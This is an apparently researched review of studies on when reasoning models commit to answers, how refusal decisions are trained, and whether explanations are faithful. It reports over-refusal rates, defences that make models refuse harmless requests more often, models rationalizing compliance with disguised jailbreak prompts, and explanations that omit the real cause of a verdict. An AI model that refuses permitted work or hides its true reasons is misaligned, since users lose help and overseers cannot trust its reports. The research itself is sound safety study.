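The model almost always chose the same tool with or without reasoning, but it changed its answer on about three quarters of the mathematics problems. Leaving out short-lived changes makes the model look more settled, because it lowers the average number of changes on the mathematics problems from 7.15 to 1.64.

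Reasoning after the answer last changes may still be useful, because a check that finds no error could have changed a wrong answer. Scalena and colleagues provide some evidence on this from gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers in the reasoning after the largest jump in confidence, 5 percent of answers changed. When they altered half of the numbers, 28 percent changed. This later text mattered less than the earlier text.

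Altering the same shares of the numbers up to the jump changed 39 and 73 percent of answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The model still had the original derivation to rely on when the researchers altered later numbers, but when they altered earlier ones, they also removed everything after the jump, which might have helped the model correct the mistakes.

Scalena and colleagues studied only cases where reasoning helped, excluding solutions where the model could answer correctly at once or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. In the remaining cases, the jump in confidence usually came after 43 to 68 percent of the reasoning tokens for gpt-oss-20b, but after only 13 to 23 percent for a Gemma 4 model. Before the jump, gpt-oss-20b sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence and later abandoned it.

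Zhang and colleagues used much shorter texts. In their basic task, a small Qwen3 model wrote five lines about whether the sum of four numbers was even, with the verdict on the last line. The model's preference settled about 17 tokens before the verdict, which appeared around token 43, so the model had already written about 26 tokens, more than half of the text, when it committed.

When the task was to compare two sums, the preference settled 31 tokens before the verdict, almost at the start of the output. Accuracy was only 84 percent, compared with 100 percent on the basic task. In eight cases, the model committed early to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that δ tracks what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is true. Their attempts at steering moved δ slightly but did not reliably change the answer.

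### Harder questions and larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues studied two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, which usually need several steps.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe accurately predicted the final answer from the beginning of the reasoning. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 outputs, its confidence in that answer stayed above 90 percent throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, its predictions began near chance and improved gradually as the model wrote. The same very large models answered both kinds of question, so this contrast is probably the best evidence that pre-commitment depends on how much work a question requires.

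Pre-commitment also depends on the model. Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions, the larger models' answers to MMLU-Redux questions were easier to predict at the start, which Boppana and colleagues attribute to greater stored knowledge. A more capable model may therefore pre-commit on questions that a weaker one has to work out. But people also give stronger models harder problems, so pre-commitment may not become more common overall.

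A probe's early prediction can be confident and still be wrong about the final answer. In one example, the question asked what a print statement would output in Python 3, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90 percent. Many steps later, DeepSeek-R1 took the difference between the two versions into account and corrected its answer, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Treating the 90 percent as a decision and stopping the model there would have produced the wrong answer.

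Cox and colleagues tried their method on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on that task steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that reasoning models rely more on the text of their reasoning because reinforcement learning trains them to use it. But steering could also have failed because GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because such models need a different technique.

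When an answer to a hard question doesn't change, it can simply mean that the model is stuck. Datta and colleagues, again ignoring brief changes, found that the answer never changed on 49 percent of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, although only 5 percent of final answers were correct. On problems from the 2026 AIME competition, accuracy was 73 percent, and the answer stayed the same on only 27 percent of problems.

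### A wrong answer that reasoning rarely corrects

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examines a trick question in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo defines the commitment as the first recommendation the model makes as its own.

Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 outputs and driving, the correct answer, in 10. Long reasoning hardly helped. Nine of the ten correct outputs used reasoning, but 85 to 100 percent of sampled outputs with reasoning were wrong, depending on the prompt. In one typical case, the reasoning briefly mentioned where the car was parked, then returned to comparing weather and effort.

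One prompt made the model answer under fixed headings, including "Action". All 40 sampled outputs in this format mistakenly recommended walking, and Jo suggests that the early "Action" heading commits the model to an answer. The evidence for this is weak. Another prompt required the same headings along with other instructions, and 15 percent of its outputs with reasoning avoided the mistake, the same share as with no system prompt.

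Jo also looked for the choice in the model's activations just before the recommendation, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of 22 outputs (68 percent), compared with 17 percent for activations from unrelated prompts. But it also answered "walk" for five of the six outputs that went on to recommend driving.

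Jo interprets this as a default towards walking that reasoning occasionally overrides at a late stage. That is plausible, but the oracle's reading barely differs between the two final answers, so it can't show that the model had committed to either. The oracle may have detected only that a short trip usually suggests walking. Its accuracy also depended on how Jo worded the question. On activations from the recommendation itself, it identified 11 of 16 "walk" answers when Jo asked it to choose between walking and driving, but only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model would give.

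### Consequences for an explicit decision token

None of these experiments trained a model to emit a decision token, but Datta and colleagues measured something close to the effect of requiring one. When they made Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 14.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 60.3 points on numerical ones, but its choice of tool almost never changed.

A token that named the tool before the reasoning would therefore nearly always match the choice this model was going to make anyway, but a token that stated a numerical answer would often force the model to choose before it had worked the answer out. The token could also influence everything written after it. DeepSeek-R1 never wrote down its early leaning on the Python question, so it had no stated answer to stay consistent with when it noticed its mistake.

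Tool decisions also differ. Datta and colleagues told the model to pick exactly one tool from a list. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied whether to call a tool at all, and found that early and late predictions could disagree in almost a fifth of cases. An early token for whether to call a tool would probably be right for most requests, but it would sometimes commit the model to a leaning that reasoning would have reversed.

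A developer could check whether a decision token reports a choice or forces one by comparing it with what the original model decides on the same prompts after reasoning. If the two matched, the token would mostly be reporting what the model would have chosen anyway. If the token instead matched early leanings that the original model later abandoned, training would have moved the decision to a point where the model was more often wrong.

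The decision token also doesn't have to come first. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize when a model's current answer was its final one. On a set of math problems, the probe fired within two sentences of the jump in confidence for 92 percent of gpt-oss-20b's solutions and too early for 6 percent. It was less reliable for the Gemma 4 model, where the figures were 62 and 16 percent. A model could learn to emit the token at this point, after working out the answer but before writing the rest of its reasoning.

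## Deciding whether to refuse before or after reasoning

A reasoning model can decide whether to refuse a request before it starts its chain of thought, or it can use the chain of thought to decide. Researchers have developed training methods for both approaches and judge the results by two kinds of mistake. Harmful compliance means answering a request that the model should have refused, and over-refusal means refusing one that it should have answered. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives "How can I kill a Python process?" as an example of a prompt that tests for over-refusal. A model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so neither error rate means much without the other.

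### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues for deciding after reasoning. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, and the paper attributes both mistakes partly to models having to respond instantly and partly to their having to infer the rules from labelled examples rather than read them directly.

The developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. They then put the written safety rules for a category of request into the prompt and have the model reason about the rules and answer. A reward model with access to the rules filters out poor examples. Next, the developers delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning still refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn to recall them. Finally,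 the developers train the model with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model to score its responses.

In OpenAI's main example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message in its chain of thought, compares the request with the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, and refuses. A model that decided at its first token would have had to decode the message internally or judge it while it was still encoded.

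OpenAI reports that o1 made fewer mistakes of both kinds than GPT-4o. However, the two models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about each request.

Open versions of the method soon followed. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses a stronger reasoning model as a teacher to write the policy reasoning, then trains a weaker model on it. Larger teachers led to safer responses. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) objects that this kind of supervised training gives as much weight to reciting the rules as to analysing the request.

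### Replacing the refusal decision

OpenAI's successor to the method changes what the model decides. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. The o3 model, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Its decision depended on the apparent intent, although the information was equally dangerous either way.

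Safe-completion training keeps the reasoning over written rules but offers three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the response's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer.

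Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse and an otherwise identical model to give safe completions, then tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The second model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The improvement in safety doesn't have this problem. It is also better evidence than the comparison between o1 and GPT-4o, because Yuan and colleagues' models differed only in their safety training.

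### PreSafe

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, argue that a model should decide whether to refuse before it reasons. They studied small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With reasoning on, the 7-billion-parameter version complied with 70.9 percent of the harmful requests in a test called StrongReject. With reasoning off, it complied with 3.1 percent, but its score on AIME 2024 fell from 50.0 to 19.3 percent. Their method, PreSafe, tries to combine the safer decisions the model makes with reasoning off and the problem-solving ability it has with reasoning on.

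The method begins with a safe model, which can be the same model with reasoning switched off. Chen and colleagues send it a set of requests and label each request 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it answers. They then train a small classifier, based on the language model BERT, to predict these labels. The classifier gives a refusal probability p′ for any request. It runs much faster than a reasoning model, so it can label many more requests.

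The next step transfers this judgment to the reasoning model. Chen and colleagues attach an auxiliary head, a single linear layer that reads the model's last-layer activations, averaged over the prompt, before any reasoning. The head outputs its own refusal probability p. The alignment loss compares the two probabilities:

L_align = −[p′ log p + (1 − p′) log(1 − p)]

If the classifier gives 0.9 and the head gives 0.5, the loss is 0.69. It falls to its minimum of 0.33 when the head also gives 0.9. Training updates both the head and the network, which pushes the network to represent prompts it should refuse differently from prompts it should answer.

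The full loss is

L = L_task + λ L_align

with λ set to 0.5. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on examples that refuse harmful requests immediately and reason before answering harmless ones. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the classifier and the head, so the finished model runs exactly like the original.

The model doesn't output a refusal token, so an operator learns of a refusal from its first words and has no token probability to compare with a threshold. Keeping the head might provide a probability to use instead, but Chen and colleagues don't test this.

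The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests. In the middle row, λ is zero, which leaves only the fine-tuning.

| Training | Harmful compliance, StrongReject | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Full PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning accounts for about 90 percent of the improvement on StrongReject, so the head matters little when requests are plainly harmful. On the disguised requests, fine-tuning accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. Across all six models, PreSafe lowered harmful compliance from 26–67 percent to 3–7 percent on StrongReject, and from 51–64 percent to 14–25 percent on WildJailbreak.

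Reasoning performance suffered little. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 89.8 to 90.7 percent on MATH-500, from 42.2 to 46.3 percent on graduate-level science questions, and from 50.0 to 46.0 percent on AIME. When the labels came from the model's own no-reasoning mode, a 14-billion-parameter version fell further on AIME, from 56.7 to 49.3 percent, while an 8-billion-parameter version gained about as much.

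The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured it with 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, which are not designed to resemble harmful requests. The six PreSafe models refused between 7.0 and 13.8 percent of them. The rate rose from 4.0 to 11.4 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model but fell for the two Qwen3 models. Refusing 11.4 percent of ordinary instructions would be a serious fault, but the judge may have counted some responses that were not refusals. It counted refusals to 11.8 percent of the instructions for the untrained Qwen3-8B, while a later study using different judges found that the same model refused only 6.0 percent of much harder prompts.

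### Does thinking change the decision?

That later study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, Princeton, 2026), tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 benign prompts that look suspicious. The benign set includes the 379 CoCoNot requests that Jain and colleagues used to test refusal tokens. Four classifiers voted on whether each final response was a refusal.

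Ri and colleagues first trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using the last-layer activations at the first token of the chain of thought. The probe reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They scored it on harmful and benign prompts separately, so that it couldn't succeed just by telling the two kinds apart. A probe that received only the identity of the first token did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

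They then measured how far apart the activations for refusals and compliances were at each stage of the reasoning:

J = ‖μ(refuse) − μ(comply)‖² / total variance within the two groups

J was high at the first token, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues saw a similar dip when they probed decisions about tools, and the reason may again be that a single mid-sentence token reveals little.

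Ri and colleagues tested whether the outcome was already fixed by cutting each chain of thought short at several points and generating eight final responses from each point. They measured variability as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight responses that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly, and it would average 0.875 if each response had an independent 50 percent chance of refusing. After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, about what a 95 to 5 split would give.

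They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after this point, but measuring variability alone doesn't prove this. A model could refuse consistently if stopped early and comply consistently if stopped later, and the variability would be low both times.

Ri and colleagues address this gap by analysing individual sentences. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34 percent of chains of thought switched sides at least once. For each switch, the researchers generated 100 final responses from the text just before it and 100 from the text after it. In about 74 percent of switches, at least 95 of the 100 responses from the earlier text already agreed on whether to refuse. In those cases, a sentence such as "but this could be dangerous" looked like deliberation when the outcome was nearly certain. Overall,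 71 to 92 percent of switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. The rest usually moved it in the direction that the text suggested, so real deliberation does occur.

Switching thinking on or off also had a limited effect. Ri and colleagues compared 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and the majority outcome was the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking made three of the models comply more often with both harmful and benign prompts, while it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse both more often. No model improved on both. Forcing models to think beyond their usual stopping point changed little.

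### Do the defences improve the decision?

Ri and colleagues then tested nine methods meant to make models reason more carefully about safety. The table shows three of them. SafePath starts the chain of thought with "Let's think about safety first." STAR-1 fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety policies, much like deliberative alignment. RAPO uses reinforcement learning to match the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. Each cell gives harmful compliance followed by over-refusal, in percent.

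| Model | No defence | SafePath | STAR-1 | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 41.0 / 45.5 | 34.7 / 35.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 39.2 / 49.8 | 17.7 / 49.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 55.4 / 53.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 71.7 / 14.8 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

In most cases, the models complied with fewer harmful prompts but refused more benign ones, which Ri and colleagues interpret as moving along a trade-off without improving it. With SafePath, Phi-4-Reasoning refused a larger share of the benign prompts (71.9 percent) than of the harmful ones (68.1 percent). The three methods that insert safety text during reasoning also mostly reduced the number of times the reasoning switched between complying and refusing.

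But a rise in one rate and a fall in the other can still hide an improvement. Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses above some cutoff, and suppose the scores of harmful and benign requests follow two bell curves of equal width. Signal detection theory measures the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, as

d′ = z(refusal rate, harmful) − z(refusal rate, benign)

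where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Moving the cutoff changes both refusal rates but not d′.

RAPO raised d′ from 0.43 to 0.78 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.26 to 0.93 on Olmo-3, so it made those models better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones and didn't just shift their threshold for refusing. On the other two models, d′ fell below zero, meaning they refused benign prompts more often than harmful ones. Ri and colleagues had to adapt RAPO to those models' format, which may have contributed. The broader conclusion still holds, because no method they tested substantially lowered both rates on any model. They didn't test PreSafe, and their largest model in these comparisons had about 20 billion parameters.

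### The first generated token

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) locate the safety problem at the start of reasoning. They compared the distilled DeepSeek reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They measured the strength of the refusal signal at each token, using directions in activation space that they had linked to refusal in the chat models. On harmful requests, the two kinds of model looked fairly similar while processing the prompt, but the signal in the reasoning models fell sharply at the first generated token.

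That token was nearly always "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that the first word reveals little about the outcome. The two studies measure different things, so one can find a readable decision where the other finds a collapse. The refusal signal can fall for every request and still fall less for the requests that the model will refuse.

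When Yang and colleagues forced the reasoning to start with the word "Safety", harmful compliance on StrongReject dropped from 49.2 to 20.1 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4 to 4.5 percent for the 8-billion-parameter one. They then trained a special token, SafeToken, for the same position and left the rest of the model unchanged. SafeToken has no readable meaning, and because the developer adds it after every prompt, it is a control code rather than a decision by the model.

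| Model | Harmful compliance, before | Harmful compliance, SafeToken | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, SafeToken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 49.2% | 4.8% | 13.2% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 37.3% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

The same kind of token didn't work when placed at the start of the prompt: the 7-billion-parameter model complied with 64.9 percent of harmful requests. This is good evidence that the beginning of the reasoning has a special influence on whether the model refuses. The explanation that the refusal signal collapses is less certain, because the signal also fell on harmless requests in the 8-billion-parameter model. Safety that depends on the first few tokens is also fragile, because anything that changes those tokens can change the outcome.

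Of the available evidence, Yang and colleagues' comparison with STAR-1 comes closest to testing an early intervention against training in policy reasoning. On the 8-billion-parameter model, STAR-1 had lower harmful compliance on WildJailbreak than the early intervention (7.8 percent against 23.2) but higher over-refusal (25.2 percent against 11.6).

### Does reasoning make models less safe?

Chen and colleagues say that reasoning degrades safety, while Ri and colleagues' results suggest that it mostly shifts the balance between complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' data aren't enough to tell which view is right, because they report harmful compliance with reasoning switched off, but not over-refusal. Models may also have refused many more harmless requests in this safer mode.

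The reported effect is nevertheless very large. One possible reason is that the DeepSeek models learned to reason by copying another model's outputs, which may have weakened their earlier safety training. In that case, models that learned to reason differently might not show the same effect. GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious when it reasoned.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, seem to offer direct evidence that reasoning does harm. They examined unsafe responses to WildJailbreak prompts and found that the model had usually recognized the danger in its chain of thought before complying, as it had in 93.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe responses. Most often, the model reasoned that a warning was enough to make an answer acceptable. In other cases it attributed an innocent motive to the user, for example by supposing that the user was a student.

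Ri and colleagues' results suggest that the model may already have been going to comply when it wrote about the danger, though these transcripts read as if it talked itself into complying. Mao and colleagues classified the text and didn't test what the model would have answered at each point. They found that training on corrected reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's harmful compliance on WildJailbreak from 35.2 to 3.2 percent, but the training could have done this by changing the model's initial leaning.

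### Which requests need reasoning

On its own test, PreSafe improves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, not just its balance between refusing and complying. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the d′ calculated from refusal rates on StrongReject and Alpaca rises from 1.34 before training to 2.81 after. However, these requests are easy to tell apart. A model can decide correctly from the prompt alone whether to refuse a request for a phishing email or a recipe, so a chain of thought adds little and creates more chances for error.

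Every method looks worse on harder prompts. GPT-OSS-20B refused 7.9 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the test behind OpenAI's claim about over-refusal, but 58.1 percent of those in the harder OR-Bench. Nobody has reported how PreSafe performs on such borderline requests, where strengthening the early decision seems most likely to cause needless refusals.

Reasoning should help when the prompt contains the necessary information in a form that takes work to extract, as with OpenAI's encoded message. When the prompt doesn't reveal the user's intent, reasoning can't establish whether someone asking about fireworks is planning a display or an attack. The model can still work out how much detail would be safe to give regardless of who is asking, but it can't express that answer if it can only choose between "refuse" and "respond".

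## Whether stating the verdict first turns reasons into rationalization

Critics worry that a model will write its reasons to fit a verdict it has already stated. Such rationalization is hard to separate from control, the main attraction of decision tokens, because both result from the stated verdict influencing the text that follows.

### One question, two verdicts

Suppose a developer trains a model to start each answer with "yes" or "no" and then explain, and a user asks whether 91 is prime. If the developer forces the first word to be "no", the model writes that 91 is 7 × 13. If the developer forces it to be "yes", the model writes that 91 is odd, that its digits add up to 10, which isn't a multiple of 3, and that it doesn't end in 0 or 5, so it must be prime. The reasons in the second explanation are all true, but they leave out divisibility by 7, so the conclusion is false.

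A model that always wrote text to match the stated verdict would score a perfect 1 on the controllability measure. It would also justify every wrong verdict, whether the mistake came from the developer, an attacker or the model's own softmax. Both results follow because the distribution of the text, p(y | x, c), depends strongly on the verdict c. The model could learn to object when a verdict doesn't fit the question, but each objection would also be a failure of control.

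A reader who only notes that the explanation supports the verdict learns little from it. Suppose 80 percent of the model's verdicts are right. Let a be the chance that the explanation supports a right verdict, and b the chance that it supports a wrong one. The chance that a supported verdict is right is then

0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2b)

With perfect control, a and b are both 1 and the result is 80 percent, which the reader already knew. If the explanation failed to support half of the wrong verdicts and 5 percent of the right ones, the result would be 88 percent. A mismatch between token and text, which counted as an error for refusal tokens, would here be a useful sign that the verdict may be wrong.

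Readers can also check the explanations themselves, for example by confirming that 7 × 13 is 91 or noticing that the other explanation never tried 7. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend using explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A medical model, for example, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Forcing both verdicts and comparing the explanations would produce such arguments with little compute. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite research in which people found explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, so many readers probably won't check.

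The problem arises only when the text makes claims that bear on the choice. CTRL's "Horror" label produces a scary story, which contains no reasons and so no rationalization. Jain and colleagues' question about Orwell is closer to the prime number example, because the respond token led the model to invent a publication date.

### Putting the reasons first

Even if a model writes its reasons before its verdict, the verdict may hardly depend on them. Cox and colleagues could predict some answers almost perfectly before the models wrote any reasoning, and the models they steered to a wrong answer often invented facts to support it.

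Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Reasons are causally faithful if the verdict depends on the written text of the reasons. They are explanatorily faithful if they describe what produced the verdict. Someone who says after dinner that they chose the restaurant because it was nearby may be explaining the choice accurately, even though saying so had no effect on it. Stating the verdict first therefore rules out causal faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. Writing the reasons first allows both kinds but does not guarantee either.

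Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations are faithful in general. They argue that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate access to how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Both objections apply whether the verdict comes before or after the explanation, though the first doesn't rule out an explanation that happens to be accurate.

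Some models are designed in a way that makes rationalization easy. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, studied a system that answered questions about images and then explained its answers. The part that wrote the explanation received features from the part that had chosen the answer, but it also received the question and the predicted answer, so it could write a plausible explanation from those two alone. Ambsdorf removed the question and answer from its input step by step. On one dataset, the words that mattered for the explanation became more similar to the words that mattered for the answer. There was no such improvement for the images or on a second dataset. Separating the explanation from the verdict is harder in an ordinary language model, because a verdict token stays in the input for everything that follows.

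Whether the verdict or the reasons come first could affect accuracy, consistency and faithfulness separately, so evidence about one can't settle the others. For example, a judge that always picks the longer of two summaries is perfectly consistent, and it is right whenever the longer summary is better. But if its explanations cite the summary's accuracy, they are unfaithful, because it chose by length.

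### Explanation order across 75 models

In 2018, Camburu and colleagues called the two orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. Their dataset, e-SNLI, contains pairs of sentences with human-written explanations. The task is to decide whether the first sentence makes the second definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Explain-then-predict later became better known as chain of thought.

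Siegel and colleagues compared giving the verdict before the explanation with giving it after, in 75 models from 13 families, using e-SNLI and two sets of common-sense questions. To measure faithfulness, they inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and ran the model again from scratch. If the word changed the verdict, a faithful explanation should mention it. They used another model to select the 5 percent of insertions that sounded most natural, and tested 20,000 insertions on each dataset.

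One of their examples is much like the two forced verdicts on 91. Qwen2.5-72B had to state which of two sentences violated common sense before explaining its choice. One sentence said that summer weather is always rainy, and the other that it is always cold. The model chose the rainy sentence and explained that summers are warm or hot, not rainy. When the rainy sentence began "in tragic summers" instead, the model chose the cold one and explained that summers are warm, not cold. Each explanation fits its verdict, and neither mentions "tragic".

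The simplest score is the share of verdict-changing words that the explanations mention, or the true positive rate (TPR), but a model could get a perfect score by always repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measure how often explanations mention words that made no difference, or the false positive rate (FPR). An earlier solution was to measure the correlation between a word's effect and its mention, but this depends heavily on how rare the verdict-changing words are. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2, the correlation is 0.41 if half of the words change the verdict, but only 0.12 if 1.4 percent do, which was the rate for Qwen2.5-72B on one dataset.

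Their new measure, F-AUROC, avoids this. They ask the model for explanations of five different lengths, plot the TPR against the FPR for each length, and take the area under the outer boundary of these points. If there were only one length, the area would be

½ + (TPR − FPR) / 2

or 0.7 in the example. A score of 0.5 means that the explanations carry no information about which words mattered, and 1 is perfect.

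Explaining first did not improve faithfulness and typically did not improve accuracy. Larger models in each family were more faithful, so size mattered more than order. Siegel and colleagues suggest that order made no difference because these tasks don't require the model to reason in advance. That is plausible, and it means the result may not apply to tasks that do. For example, order might matter a great deal for faithfulness on numerical questions, where Qwen3-4B lost 60 points of accuracy when Datta and colleagues made it answer without reasoning.

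The test also measures only explanatory faithfulness, so it can't show whether the verdict depended on reasons written before it. Models tended to be more confident in their verdicts after writing an explanation, which hints that it did. Whichever a model writes first, the reason or the verdict, can commit it to the other.

Another weakness is that an explanation gets credit for any appearance of the inserted word. In one case where Qwen2.5-72B explained first, adding "unfalteringly" to a sentence about waiting in line reversed the verdict. The explanation got credit for quoting the sentence with the new word in it, even though it based the verdict on the ambiguity of "mouse" in the other sentence. The questions were also all about everyday facts, so the models had no incentive to hide their reasons. Siegel and colleagues warn that faithfulness could be lower where an honest explanation would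 reveal something people disapprove of.

### Labels that sway a judge

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, and many ask for a verdict followed by a short explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant labels affect such judges. They built a dataset of 1,000 summaries and used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges. In most tests, both summaries in a pair came from the same language model and had much the same content. Two people each checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

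The judges saw each pair without labels and with three kinds of label. The "true" labels said that a language model wrote summary 1 and that an older, extractive method wrote summary 2. The flipped labels said the reverse, and the placebo labels looked credible but carried no information. (When both summaries came from a language model, the "true" labels were of course partly false.)

Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. In the direct procedure, the judge gives a verdict and then explains it. In the structured procedure, the judge considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on the same four criteria and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It can't change these notes afterwards. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each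 criterion, and the totals determine the verdict.

Each cell below gives the share of verdicts for summary 1, followed by the share of ties, both averaged over the five judges.

| Procedure | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51% / 0% | 92% / 0% | 86% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Structured | 14% / 76% | 79% / 14% | 78% / 14% | 58% / 16% |
| Locked evidence | 5% / 89% | 6% / 89% | 6% / 89% | 6% / 89% |

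Their main measure of label anchoring compares each condition with the unlabelled one. Let F be the rise in the share of verdicts for the summary that the labels favour, O the rise for the other summary, and T the rise in ties, counting any fall as zero. Then

anchoring = F / (F + O + T)

With true labels, anchoring was 1.00 for every direct judge, 0.91 to 1.00 for structured judges, and 0.00 to 0.77 with locked evidence.

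This ratio measures the direction of a change but not its size. The 0.77 comes from Qwen2.5-7B, whose verdicts for summary 1 rose from 58 to 68 in 1,000, while its verdicts for summary 2 rose by 3. A shift of one percentage point therefore scores nearly as high as the structured Gemma judge's 58-point shift, which scores 0.93. The contrast is much clearer in percentage points, because true labels moved the direct judges by 29 to 49 points and the structured judges by 55 to 71, but moved the locked-evidence judges by at most one.

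The results with flipped labels are harder to interpret. Direct judges still mostly chose summary 1, but they scored about zero on anchoring because flipped labels favour summary 2 and the formula gives zero when judges move the other way. The paper's main text describes this as negligible anchoring, while its appendix describes the same counts as strong anchoring. If the judges had preferred whichever summary carried the language-model label, swapping the labels should have reversed their choices. The experiment shows that irrelevant labels affect verdicts, but not that the judges follow what the labels mean.

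### What locking the evidence changes

Locked evidence helped even though the judge could still see the labels while writing its notes, so hiding the labels can't explain the improvement. It also helped when Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text. Explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising the summary's detail, 15 to 26 percent of the time with locked evidence, 30 to 55 percent with direct verdicts, and 48 to 70 percent with structured verdicts.

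The structured judges did worst, although they were supposed to reason before deciding. However, the printed prompt for that procedure asks for the verdict first and the explanation second, so a judge that followed the format would have written no reasons before its verdict. The comparison is therefore mainly between a single reply and a sequence of separate steps with fixed notes, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the order of reasons and verdict.

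A second complication is that the locked-evidence judges declared a tie about 89 percent of the time, and labels would have no effect on a judge that always declared a tie. Ties were usually right for these pairs. But Tapwal and colleagues' results are about consistency, and they don't show that a judge using locked evidence still picks the better summary when there is one.

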